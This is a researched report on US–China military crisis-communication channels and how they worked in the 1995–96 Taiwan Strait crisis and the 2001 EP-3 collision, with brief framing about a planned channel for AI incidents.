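# US–China military hotlines in actual crises: who called, who answered, and what it suggests for an AI emergency

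## What channels link the two militaries, and how is a call made?

On 4 February 2023, a few hours after an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, over an emergency telephone link between the two defense ministries. Wei declined, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. Five days later, China's defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

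The link that Austin tried is one of several. Since 1998 the United States and China, whose ships and aircraft meet regularly in the South China Sea and around Taiwan, have set up direct lines, regular meetings and written rules so that officials can talk when something goes wrong. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, including its navy and air force, handles most of this on the Chinese side. Two China specialists formerly at the U.S. Institute of Peace judge in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026) that Beijing is willing to negotiate such arrangements but rarely uses them once a crisis has started. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up another channel for incidents involving AI, which makes the history of the older ones relevant to an AI emergency.

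| Channel | Who talks to whom | Purpose | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential link (1998) | The two heads of state | Fast, direct conversation between leaders | No public sign that either side has ended it |
| Maritime consultative agreement, MMCA (1998) | Naval and air officers | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | Active: met in Shanghai, 18–20 November |
| Defense telephone link (2008, video since 2015) | Defense ministers, or other senior officials and officers | Calls on urgent matters, by request | No public sign that either side has ended it; current use unclear |
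| Rules of behavior (2014) | Crews of ships and aircraft | Safe conduct and signals when they meet | Active: officers reviewed them in Shanghai in November |
| Notification of major military activities (2014) | The two defense ministries | Telling the other side about major military activities | Unclear |
| Crisis communications working group (2020) | Pentagon policy officials and PLA foreign-relations officers | Working out how to communicate before and during a crisis | Active: met in Washington, 2–3 November |
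| Theater commander calls | The US commander in the Pacific and the heads of PLA theater commands | Contact between officers who command the forces in the region | Contact resumed at a meeting around 1 September |
| Defense attachés and embassies | Diplomats and attachés with the host government | Everyday business, and messages when other channels are quiet | Active |

Half of the rows in the table are meetings or texts. After a collision, the two sides could talk immediately only through the presidential link, the defense telephone link, a call between theater commanders, or the embassies.

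The first telephone line was the presidential link, which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced in April 1998. President Bill Clinton said it would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). In January 1998, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Chi Haotian had signed the maritime consultative agreement in Beijing. It created a forum for discussion but not a hotline, and either side may leave on three months' written notice (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998). The defense telephone link followed in February 2008, after years of talks (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reports that Defense Secretary Robert Gates tried the link that April with a short call to congratulate his new counterpart on a promotion.

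Later additions tended to follow disputes. Freeman and McFarland note that talks on the presidential link began after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. The two non-binding memoranda of 2014, on rules of behavior and on notification, came in the year that Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the PLA and Beijing walked out of a joint group on cybersecurity. The crisis communications working group dates from 2020, the year of the dispute over COVID-19 and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. A cybercrime hotline, dating from 2016, is separate from the military channels.

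The evidence from late 2026 is better for meetings than for calls. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that the November session of the working group was its fourth. The American statement, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), calls the group annual, though four sessions since it began in 2020 is fewer than one a year. According to that statement, the participants discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis, so they evidently consider the existing ones incomplete. Two weeks later, naval and air officers met under the maritime consultative agreement, reviewed the year's conduct under the rules of behavior and set an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

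Contact between commanders has been less regular. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, held a video call with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command in September 2024 and met a Chinese counterpart in Hawaii later that month, a meeting covered in Defense One's *‘Every lever of statecraft’ needed to overcome Pacific threats, commander says* (2024). Contact then lapsed for two years, until Paparo met General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command at a conference in Canada. U.S. Pacific Command's *Readout of Adm. Samuel J. Paparo’s Meetings* (2026) describes this as their first in-person meeting. Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus* (2026) dates the wider revival of military dialogue to a meeting of the two countries' leaders in San Francisco in 2023. It also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth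 announced an agreement on direct military channels in November 2025, after talks with his Chinese counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun.

No one has publicly described a new line resulting from that agreement. After President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). By mid-November they had not signed it. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, attributes the delay to disagreement inside the US administration, though Beijing has usually been the slower party in the past.

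### From request to conversation

The defense telephone link is encrypted, and calls on it are arranged in writing. An office in one capital sends its counterpart in the other a proposal that names the person who wants to talk and the person they hope to reach, gives the reason, and suggests a date and time (with the time zone) and an alternative date. The proposal also specifies voice, video or an ordinary unsecured line. The receiving office passes the request to its superiors, who decide whether to accept. If they do, the two offices settle a time, and the ministers or generals join the line only after that.

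In a 2015 annex to the notification memorandum, the two ministries set out how to arrange a call. The side that wants one should ordinarily give 48 hours' notice. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours, and both should try to complete the call within 48 hours of the first proposal. Other accounts usually mention 48 hours too, but the annex does not make it the deadline for a reply. An Associated Press story that Fortune carried, from the week after the balloon call, describes an agreement that gives the receiving side 48 hours or more to respond, though nothing in it prevents senior officials from talking immediately.

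In a crisis the caller may skip the notice. If the person requested is unavailable, either side can propose someone else, including someone more junior, and if the encrypted line is down, the two sides should consider an unsecured one. But the annex doesn't shorten the deadline for replying, so the two governments could take a full day to agree to a call and hold it on the second day without either being late. The whole mechanism is also voluntary.

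Chinese officials introduced the link differently. Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008) described its aim as "instant contact" between defense and military leaders, especially in emergencies. Both descriptions can be true, because the procedure governs how two people agree to use the link, and the connection is instant once they have agreed.

Calls on the link go to staff rather than straight to a minister. David Sedney, a former Pentagon official who negotiated the link, told the Associated Press that the Chinese staff picked up American test calls and accepted good wishes on Chinese holidays. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then, in Sedney's words, "Nothing would happen." This is one American's account and covers only the years he dealt with, but it agrees with Pacific Forum, which found in 2022 that the two sides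 used the link regularly but only for routine business.

When US officials pressed for a hotline with China, they had the Moscow hotline in mind. Washington and Moscow set that line up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and went on to use it dozens of times. Freeman and McFarland suggest that this experience led Americans to expect the other side to see any hotline message as urgent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the Moscow line at first carried only text, so that leaders had time to read before they replied, and its American end was in the Pentagon's command center.

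### Who sits at each end

Austin's and Wei's jobs look the same. The American secretary of defense, whose department the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, is in the chain of command. Orders go from the president through the secretary to the commanders in the field, so a secretary who learns by phone that a Chinese destroyer has lost steering can tell American ships to keep clear of it.

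Unlike the US secretary of defense, the Chinese defense minister commands no forces. The minister receives foreign visitors, travels, gives speeches and takes calls from foreign defense ministers. The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body with a parallel state body, commands the forces, and Xi chairs it. A minister on the defense telephone link can therefore listen, state a position that others have approved and carry a message back, but cannot order a change at sea during the call. The minister is still the US secretary's counterpart under protocol.

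A vice chairman of the commission would be a closer match for the secretary in authority over troops, but recent purges have reduced the number of candidates. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that Beijing removed two generals from the commission in August 2026, leaving two active members on a body that once had seven. The removed generals were Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman and the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) announced their expulsion from the party and the armed forces on 21 September, the same week as Xi's visit to the United States.

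The commission's only remaining members are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also holds a post overseeing discipline inside the military (Wu, 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). The defense minister therefore now has no seat on it. The minister was already distant from command in 2023, but this is now easier to see.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, advises the president and the secretary and commands no forces either. The chairman's usual counterpart is the chief of the Joint Staff Department, the post Liu held. This pairing is more useful in a crisis than the one between ministers because the Chinese officer works inside the commission, close to its decisions.

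One step down, an American admiral in Hawaii leads all US forces in the region. The command was renamed Indo-Pacific Command in 2018 but now uses its older name, U.S. Pacific Command, in its own announcements. The PLA divides the same waters among several theater commands. The Eastern Theater Command is responsible for the Taiwan Strait and the Southern for the South China Sea. Paparo has dealt with both. Even with a phone number for each, an American commander would have to choose which to call, and an incident between the two areas might not clearly be either commander's responsibility.

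The Chinese officials who arrange these contacts also answer to the commission. When defense talks resumed in January 2024, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China met with Major General Song Yanchao of the commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. The Chinese officer at the working group in November 2026, Senior Colonel Wang Wei, came from the same office. The office handles foreign contact, so an American who reaches it is talking to people who are close to the commission but cannot give orders themselves.

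Foreign ministry diplomats handle some of the contact. In July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, received Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu rather than a general, and days later one of Colby's deputies spoke at the Chinese embassy in Washington about communication between the two countries, as Robson (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes*. Embassies matter in emergencies because an ambassador or defense attaché is already in the other capital and can ask for a meeting without an encrypted line.

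Even the right counterpart may not be authorized to speak. Freeman and McFarland argue that American officers further down the chain may decide things in real time, while a Chinese officer who talked to a foreign government on his own initiative would risk being accused of foreign influence. They say nobody on the Chinese side wants to pick up until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If they are right, a junior substitute, as permitted by the 2015 annex, would help an American caller less than it seems to on paper.

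### Declined, unanswered, and first contact

Talk of calls that Beijing does not answer can mean either declined calls, where the other side received the request and refused it, or unanswered calls, where nobody picked up or replied. Austin's request was declined when Wei refused to speak to him. Days later, Assistant Secretary of Defense Ely Ratner told senators that American generals kept trying to open more lines of communication and that the PLA "is not answering that call", but he meant those efforts in general. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy's top officer when Chinese vessels surrounded an American ship in March 2009, described an unanswered call to the Associated Press: "No one answered. It just rang." Sedney's calls also count as unanswered because, although a person picked up, the promised callbacks never came.

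A refusal shows that the equipment works and that the request reached someone with the authority to reject it, and it usually comes with a reason, which is itself a message. Silence leaves the caller guessing whether the minister is away, the staff are afraid to pass the request on, or the leadership is undecided. Under the 2015 terms, a written refusal within 24 hours is a proper reply, but silence is a lapse. Sources do not always make clear which occurred. Freeman and McFarland write that Austin and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, "were unable to reach" their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. That could describe either a refusal or silence.

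In either case, the governments may still be in touch through another channel. A call to the defense minister may fail while an ambassador reaches the foreign ministry the same evening. First contact therefore means the first exchange about an incident between officials of the two governments, by any channel. The delay is counted from the incident rather than from the first attempt to call, so it includes hours lost on the caller's own side.

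## How did the two governments communicate in the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis?

In 1995 neither the presidential link nor the defense telephone link existed. American and Chinese officials communicated through embassies, visits, meetings at international conferences, and the press. Beijing closed several of these channels in the first weeks of the crisis but reopened most of them that autumn, so the two governments were talking again when the crisis peaked in March 1996.

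The dispute began over a visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan has its own government, but Beijing regards the island as part of China, and Washington has had only unofficial relations with Taiwan since 1979. In April 1995, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Foreign Minister Qian Qichen that admitting Lee would be "inconsistent" with that arrangement. Congress then called for Lee's admission, with one dissenting vote across both houses, and President Bill Clinton gave way (Ross, 2000, *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*). Lee spoke at Cornell University, his alma mater, on 9 June. China responded with missile tests and exercises that continued until Taiwan's presidential election in March 1996.

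| Date | Event | How the other capital learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 1995 | Clinton approves Lee's visit | Public decision, contrary to private assurances |
| 21–24 July | China fires six missiles into the sea north of Taiwan | Public notice on 18 July naming the area |
| 15–25 August | Chinese ships and aircraft hold live-fire exercises off Fujian province | Public notice of a closure area |
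| 24 October | Clinton and President Jiang Zemin meet in New York | In person |
| November | The PLA rehearses a landing on Dongshan Island | Chinese statements, while a Pentagon official is in Beijing |
| 8 March 1996 | China fires three missiles into waters off Taiwan's two main ports | Public notice a few days earlier |
| 10 March | Washington announces that two carrier groups are on their way | Press statements |
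| 13 March | China fires a fourth missile | Within the dates already announced |

Lee won the election on 23 March with just over half the vote, and the exercises ended within days.

Ross interviewed American officials and Chinese policy analysts, whom he does not name. The other full history is *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders, 2022), a National Defense University study. Gunness and Saunders interviewed 29 people from the United States and Taiwan and compared their accounts with American intelligence and diplomatic reports from the time. For Chinese thinking they rely on declassified American intelligence, Qian's memoir and the biography of a Chinese general, so their account of the Chinese side is thinner.

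### What Beijing cut and what stayed open

Beijing first cut contact between senior officials. It cancelled Defense Minister Chi Haotian's visit to Washington, cut short a visit by the head of its air force, and suspended talks on arms proliferation and human rights. On 16 June it recalled Ambassador Li Daoyu, and it stopped visits at the level of vice minister and above.

The July missile launches came during this gap. Gunness and Saunders found that China made no direct contact with Washington about them. The first meeting of senior officials recorded in either history was on 1 August, eleven days after the first missile, when Christopher and Qian met at a conference in Brunei, as they had arranged before the launches. Christopher handed over a letter in which Clinton told Jiang that the United States opposed independence for Taiwan. Christopher also told Qian in person that future visits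 by Taiwan's leaders would be unofficial and rare. Qian thought this was not enough, partly because the promise about visits was not in the letter.

Under Secretary of State Peter Tarnoff spent four days in Beijing in late August, and accounts of what he said differ. In the American versions, he repeated Christopher's assurances. In Qian's memoir, as Gunness and Saunders summarize it, he offered firmer limits on visits, which persuaded Chinese leaders to restore high-level contact. A telephone line probably would not have produced a clearer understanding than four days of talks did.

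After the presidents met in October, Li returned to Washington and Beijing accepted a new American ambassador. Military contact resumed in mid-November, when Assistant Secretary of Defense Joseph Nye visited Beijing during the landing exercise. Nye told Chinese officials privately that the exercises were counterproductive, but according to Ross he did not press the point. When a Chinese analyst asked what the United States would do if China attacked Taiwan, Nye said it would depend on the circumstances. He recalled that in 1950 Washington had said it would stay out of Korea, then quickly intervened.

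### Dinner with Liu Huaqiu

By February 1996 the PLA had gathered more than 100,000 troops in Fujian, across the strait from Taiwan. American diplomats had begun warning Chinese officials in their conversations, citing the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law under which Washington would regard an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as a matter of "grave concern". Gunness and Saunders report that Beijing responded by collecting more intelligence on a possible American intervention, so the warnings did get through. But the PLA apparently concluded that the US military was unlikely to react to the exercises.

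Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was setting up a dialogue with Liu Huaqiu, a vice foreign minister who also headed a Communist Party committee on foreign affairs. They had arranged to meet in Washington on 7 March. The PLA fired its first missiles that day (early on 8 March in China). The two governments' first contact after the launch came within hours, over dinner, but only because Liu's visit was already scheduled.

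Christopher and Defense Secretary William Perry joined the dinner to reinforce the message. Perry later said he had told Liu that the tests were "reckless" and "aggressive", that the United States had ample military power to protect its interests in the region, and that continuing them would be a serious mistake. Lake said the exercises threatened vital American interests. Liu replied that China had no intention of using force against Taiwan. The Americans were not sure whether to believe him. But according to Ross, Beijing gave the same assurance through other diplomatic channels, and administration officials already thought an attack unlikely.

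Perry decided after the dinner that the United States had to show force, and proposed sending a carrier group through the strait. State Department and White House officials wanted something less provocative, and General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the ships farther from Chinese coastal weapons. At a meeting that Gunness and Saunders date to 9 March and Ross to 10 March, they agreed to send two carrier groups but keep them outside the strait. Neither history mentions a private notice to Beijing before the public announcement on 10 March. Qian replied in public that the United States was the reckless one.

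Ross found that some Chinese policymakers were especially angry because Washington had sent the carriers despite receiving an assurance that China would not attack. They saw this as an attempt to humiliate China. But the Americans were also thinking of other governments, which a private understanding with Liu could not have reassured. Christopher wrote in his memoir, which Ross quotes, that Asian and Pacific nations "looked to the United States to preserve stability" and that Washington therefore had to act.

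### Signals without a line

Before firing missiles into the sea, a government announces the area and dates so that ships and aircraft can keep away. This worked as a safety measure, and Ross notes that the tests did not interfere with shipping in or out of Taiwan. China conveyed its threat through its choice of target areas. The July area was 80 to 100 miles from Taiwan, but one of the March areas was barely 20 miles from the port of Keelung. Chinese analysts told Ross that their leaders had deliberately chosen nearby areas because more distant ones would have had no effect.

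Nobody could tell from these notices what China would do after the last date. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Missile Diplomacy* called the zones a "virtual blockade" of Taiwan's ports. U.S. intelligence agencies thought China was making a show of force to influence the election, although one senior intelligence officer thought the PLA might try to close the ports.

The US Navy signalled through the position and speed of its ships. The *Independence* group stayed east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* group sailed from the Persian Gulf under orders not to hurry, and got no closer than the waters near the Philippines. Ross learned from Chinese analysts that China's leaders noticed its slow pace, so the leaders understood this part of the message. The *Independence* also carried more than 100 members of the press, some of whom broadcast from the ship.

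In ADST's oral history *Taiwan vs. China* (2015), Howard Lange, the State Department's coordinator for Taiwan during the crisis, described sending the carriers as a gesture to Beijing first, American public opinion second and Taipei third. He also remembered the missile tests ending before the carriers were sent. That cannot be right, because China fired its fourth missile three days after the United States announced the deployment.

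Ross gives the best evidence of a signal that failed. American officials deliberately kept their response to the 1995 exercises mild because they thought China needed to vent its anger over the visa and wanted Taiwan to learn that provoking Beijing had consequences. Chinese leaders took the mild response to mean that Washington was not taking their threats seriously and would go on resisting their demands, so they decided to make the next round of exercises more provocative.

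The Americans made a similar mistake after the October summit, when they believed that Beijing had accepted their position on Taiwan and was ready to move on to other subjects. In fact Chinese leaders had put the issue aside until they had more leverage. Qian had said publicly that the two sides had not reached complete agreement, but the Americans did not take this in.

One American ship movement became an unintended signal. On 19 December 1995 the *Nimitz* became the first American carrier to pass through the Taiwan Strait since 1979, taking that route to avoid bad weather. Washington did not publicize the passage, and American officials believed that Chinese leaders did not know about it. In late January Taiwan's government told the press about it, while also publicizing other signs of American military support.

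Unofficial messages added to the confusion. The Washington Post reported that Chinese visitors who claimed army connections warned the Pentagon in 1996 that China would fire a missile an hour for six days. That would have been 144 missiles, but China fired four. American analysts discounted many such threats because the PLA lacked the means to carry them out, and they believed China had planted some of them. Gunness and Saunders also quote a senior Chinese official saying the United States would stay out "because you value Los Angeles more than you value Taipei", a view many PLA officers shared. The carriers surprised many Chinese leaders, and Ross concludes that these leaders had misjudged American resolve.

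### Would a military line have helped?

Some evidence suggests that a military hotline would have helped. The two defense establishments had no senior contact in July 1995, and in March 1996 the Americans were relying on the word of a diplomat who did not command the missiles. Chinese officers also misjudged what the United States would do, and an American general could have corrected them.

An American defense official was in Beijing in November 1995 and chose not to press the issue. American diplomats did give warnings in early 1996, but the PLA discounted them. The central misjudgment was about how much Washington was willing to risk, and it is not obvious that a phone call would have been more convincing than the warnings. China was also addressing voters in Taiwan, whom a military hotline would not reach.

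Washington largely understood Beijing's limits well enough to manage without a hotline, but Beijing did not know Washington's limit until the carriers arrived. American agencies agreed that the PLA was too weak to invade, and Perry said that attacking Taiwan would be "a dumb thing" for China to do. Chinese leaders also knew their own limits. A declassified Defense Intelligence Agency report from September 1995, which Gunness and Saunders use, describes the July launches as one of several options the PLA had given the leadership, and not the most aggressive one. PLA sources say they had told Jiang frankly what their forces could and could not do.

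A hotline would have been most useful after an accident. American leaders worried that an accident, especially with a missile, could escalate quickly. In late February Shalikashvili had briefed Clinton on military options up to and including nuclear weapons, and several participants remember Clinton saying that they had to do everything possible to avoid that. If a missile had hit a ship, the two governments would have had to communicate through their embassies, with help from Liu if he was in Washington at the time.

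An accident was most likely between Taiwan and the PLA, whose aircraft were flying close to each other. People interviewed by Gunness and Saunders said that Taiwan's air force switched off its encryption so the PLA could hear that it was ready, and that its ground controllers may have warned Chinese pilots directly. Taiwan also feared that the PLA would seize one of its small outlying islands, and planned to fight back if it did. American officials did not share this fear or fully understand it.

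Washington dealt with this danger by talking to Taipei. Pentagon officials told a visiting Taiwanese general not to "fire the first shot". On 11 March Lake's deputy, Sandy Berger, and Tarnoff secretly met the head of Taiwan's National Security Council in New York and persuaded Taiwan to put off its own exercises. An American interviewee told Gunness and Saunders that the Chinese embassy was told the reasons for the meeting and did not complain. If so, Washington could still communicate with Beijing through the embassy at the height of the crisis.

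### From the crisis to the 1998 agreements

The two governments repaired their political relationship before setting up a phone link. On 22 March 1996 each announced that it had been the one to postpone yet another planned visit by Chi. In July Lake went to Beijing and suggested that the presidents exchange visits. Jiang went to Washington in October 1997, and Clinton went to China in June 1998.

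The two 1998 agreements came in the months between those visits. Freeman and McFarland point out that the talks on the presidential link followed from the confrontation. The evidence that the maritime agreement did too is mainly its timing. Neither history records a close call between American and Chinese ships or aircraft in 1995–96.

During the same months, Beijing obtained the public assurance about Taiwan that it had sought throughout the crisis. In 1995 Washington had given its assurances only in confidence and had refused to put them in a joint communiqué. After Jiang's visit, American officials said publicly for the first time that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. Albright repeated this in Beijing on 30 April 1998, the month the phone link was announced, and Clinton said it in Shanghai two months later. The link was therefore part of a broader political bargain,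 and probably not the part that mattered most to Beijing.

Ross mentions no telephone call between Clinton and Jiang during the crisis. After Lee described Taiwan's relationship with the mainland as "special state-to-state" in July 1999, Clinton immediately called Jiang to say that American policy had not changed. Ross does not say whether the call went over the new link.

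## How long did it take to reach Beijing after the 2001 aircraft collision?

The presidential link was about a year old when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake on 8 May and wrote to Jiang the next day, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang would not take Clinton's call for several days. On 13 May China's ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, told the White House that Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*. The presidents spoke on the night of 14 May, at Clinton's request, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). Clinton had waited about six days to apologize by phone.

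On the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a slow four-engined plane that collects electronic signals, was flying in international airspace about 70 miles off Hainan, a large island in southern China. Two Chinese F-8 fighters were shadowing it when one of them collided with its left wing and crashed. China searched for the fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, for two weeks and never found him. The EP-3 lost its nose cone and fell several thousand feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control. Osborn's emergency calls got no reply, and he landed without permission at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan. The Americans now needed information from China as well as a chance to make their case. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

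The Chinese government has always blamed the EP-3, which it says turned suddenly into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) says Wang probably misjudged a close pass while trying to impress or intimidate the Americans.

Wang flew for the PLA Navy's air arm, which also ran the airfield. Freeman and McFarland, and the host of a Georgetown University podcast, mistakenly assign his plane to the air force. Tang (2009), China's foreign minister at the time, also writes of "air force jets" at one point in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, but later describes Wang as a squadron commander in the naval air forces. The distinction mattered for anyone trying to warn the right people. American officials had already noticed that Chinese pilots behaved well over the East China Sea but took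 risks over the South China Sea, and they traced the risky flying to the naval unit on Hainan. Washington had protested formally on 28 December 2000. A few weeks before the collision, Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, had the defense attaché in Beijing deliver another warning. Blair never found out whether it went beyond the officers who received it.

The table combines the Congressional Research Service's chronology with times that two of the participants remembered, Tang and the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher.

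| Beijing time | Event | Time since the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April, 09:07 | The planes collide | – |
| 1 April, 09:33 | The EP-3 lands at Lingshui | 26 minutes |
| 1 April, about 15:00 | US Pacific Command publishes a first statement | 6 hours |
| 1 April, about 21:00 | The foreign ministry summons Prueher | 12 hours |
| 1 April, about 22:00 | Beijing announces the collision | 13 hours |
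| 3 April, about midnight | An American general sees the crew | 63 hours |
| 5 April, evening | Prueher submits the first draft of a letter | 4½ days |
| 11 April, 17:30 | Tang accepts the final letter | 10 days |
| 12 April, morning | The crew leaves Hainan | 11 days |
| 3 July | The last of the EP-3 leaves Hainan | 3 months |

### The first twelve hours

Accounts usually say the Chinese silence lasted twelve hours, but they disagree about what ended it. Freeman and McFarland write that the foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer Prueher's call. Passey (2024) writes in *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won’t Stop A War* that twelve hours passed before Prueher could meet anyone from the ministry.

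Prueher, a retired admiral and naval aviator, had led Pacific Command before Clinton sent him to Beijing. In *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), an oral history from The Wire China, he recalls that the ministry was not accepting calls from the embassy. At about nine in the evening it called him, said it needed to see him right away, and received him that night. So the two sides spoke only when the ministry was ready to call.

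Prueher's clock times are approximate. He told Georgetown that he learned at about 9:08 a.m. that the plane was safely down, which is 25 minutes before it landed. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official who worked on the crisis in Washington, puts the first meeting at 7 p.m., "almost 12 hours after the event", though that would be ten hours. Prueher was in the room and has said 9 p.m. in two separate interviews. That also fits better with the Chinese announcement about an hour later. The embassy's political counselor, Jim Moriarty, remembers a wait of three days, but he was probably thinking of the first meeting with Tang, on 4 April.

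The PLA was no easier to reach. Passey reports American complaints that neither it nor the ministry returned high-level calls.

Washington could bear the silence partly because it knew almost from the start that the crew was alive. Their last message to Pacific Command said that they had landed and were okay. Blair had always assumed that a collision would bring both planes down. Osborn thinks that if his crew had died, Americans might have decided that China had shot them down. The only witnesses would have been Chinese, and their government took thirteen hours to say anything in public.

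Having heard nothing from Beijing, Washington put out a short statement asking for the early release of the crew and the plane. Johnson says the Chinese resented this and thought the matter belonged at a much higher level, perhaps between the presidents. Tang complains that the statement on Pacific Command's website did not mention the missing pilot. The unanswered calls therefore did some damage, because by the time the two sides met, each had taken a public position or was about to.

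The first meeting produced little information. Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong told Prueher that the American plane had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed a Chinese plane and landed without permission. He said China demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher rejected every point.

Zhou's ministry said that American officials could see the crew the next day, but when the defense attaché, Brigadier General Neal Sealock, went to Hainan with consular officers, the Chinese officer in charge there turned them away. Eighteen hours after the landing, Blair complained to reporters in Hawaii that the crew had not been able to contact their unit or their families, according to Scoop's *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident* (2001). After 32 hours, Prueher called the refusal "inexplicable and unacceptable" at a news conference covered by the Taipei Times (2001). On 2 April, Bush said in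 *Remarks on the United States Navy Surveillance Aircraft Incident* (2001) that his government had been in contact with China's, but that he was troubled that China had not answered the request for access. Sealock finally saw the crew around midnight on 3 April. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military, which was holding the crew.

### Beijing on a Sunday

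Some of the delay had ordinary causes. It was a Sunday, and Johnson heard later that Jiang and most of the other leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. As far as he could tell, the foreign ministry had nothing like the State Department's operations center, which has staff on duty around the clock. Tang, the foreign minister, was changing planes in Nice. China's ambassador in Paris told him about the collision that afternoon, when it was already evening in Beijing, so he may have learned of it at about the time his ministry called Prueher.

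China's leaders also had trouble finding out what had happened. At a seminar in Beijing some years later, Blair learned that five reports had gone up from Hainan, including ones from the navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor. No two agreed. Chinese participants told him that officials had not worked out what to do, and proudly presented a new system for managing crises.

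From the first evening, Beijing publicly blamed the American plane for the crash. Some American commentators suspected the PLA of lying to Jiang to cover up its pilot's mistake. Moriarty thought he saw a sign of this when Prueher used his hands to show Tang why a slow plane flying a parallel course could not have rammed a faster one 300 meters away. The diplomats in the front rows looked shocked, while the men behind them, whom Moriarty took for PLA officers, stared straight ahead. This is one man's reading of faces, and Prueher does not remember anyone from the PLA attending. The Congressional Research Service found little sign that the military was in charge. Jiang and the diplomats spoke first, and the defense ministry issued no statement until 4 April.

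The foreign ministry would not speak until party leaders had decided on a line. When Tang got back to Beijing on 3 April, Zhou told him that the "Center", meaning the party leadership, had already set the overall approach and the tactics, and that Zhou had gone to see Prueher under those instructions. Prueher also concluded that Chinese officials wanted a plan before they talked to anybody. On 4 April Jiang left for a long-planned tour of Latin America. He put Hu Jintao, then vice president, in charge of the matter and told Tang that the foreign ministry should coordinate the departments.

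Officials in Hainan were waiting for Beijing too. Ted Gong, a consular officer who went there, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that he could speak to top American officials almost immediately. The Chinese officials he met told him that they had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know exactly what Beijing was doing. Someone on the Chinese side could make an urgent decision quickly, though. According to Osborn, the second fighter's pilot asked for permission to shoot down the EP-3 and was refused.

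The state of the relationship made both governments more careful. Bush had taken office in January after a campaign in which he called China a strategic competitor. Relations had improved by March. Bush had written Jiang a friendly letter and planned to go to Beijing in October, and Qian Qichen, now vice premier, had visited the White House. Tang could not sleep on the flight home because he worried that the collision would undo this progress. In Washington, White House staff asked whether China was testing an inexperienced president. The new defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, asked Blair a similar question, and Blair told him that a junior pilot had acted on his own. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, told the White House much the same, so the Americans answered the most dangerous question of the crisis without help from Beijing.

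Wilder also says that Jiang, the foreign minister and the defense minister would not get on the phone, which left the White House very frustrated. He does not specify which line the White House tried, or whether the Chinese side declined the calls or left them unanswered. Tang's explanation is that leaders at the time rarely telephoned each other and governments mostly used letters and resident diplomats. His own first call with Secretary of State Colin Powell, on 28 June, was about Iraq. That custom can't be the whole explanation, since Jiang had spoken to Clinton by phone in 1999, but it suggests that Chinese officials would not have seen a missed call as a serious breach.

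### What the maritime agreement did and did not do

The maritime consultative agreement, then three years old, had not stopped the risky intercepts. It also did not include a hotline, so it gave Prueher no one to call that Sunday morning.

The agreement's best chance of being used came after the collision, when the Pentagon suggested on 5 April that it might provide a basis for discussing the accident. Beijing decided against using it and ruled out any meeting between the two militaries. When talks about the accident and the aircraft opened on 18 April, a Pentagon delegation met Lu Shumin, a Chinese foreign ministry official.

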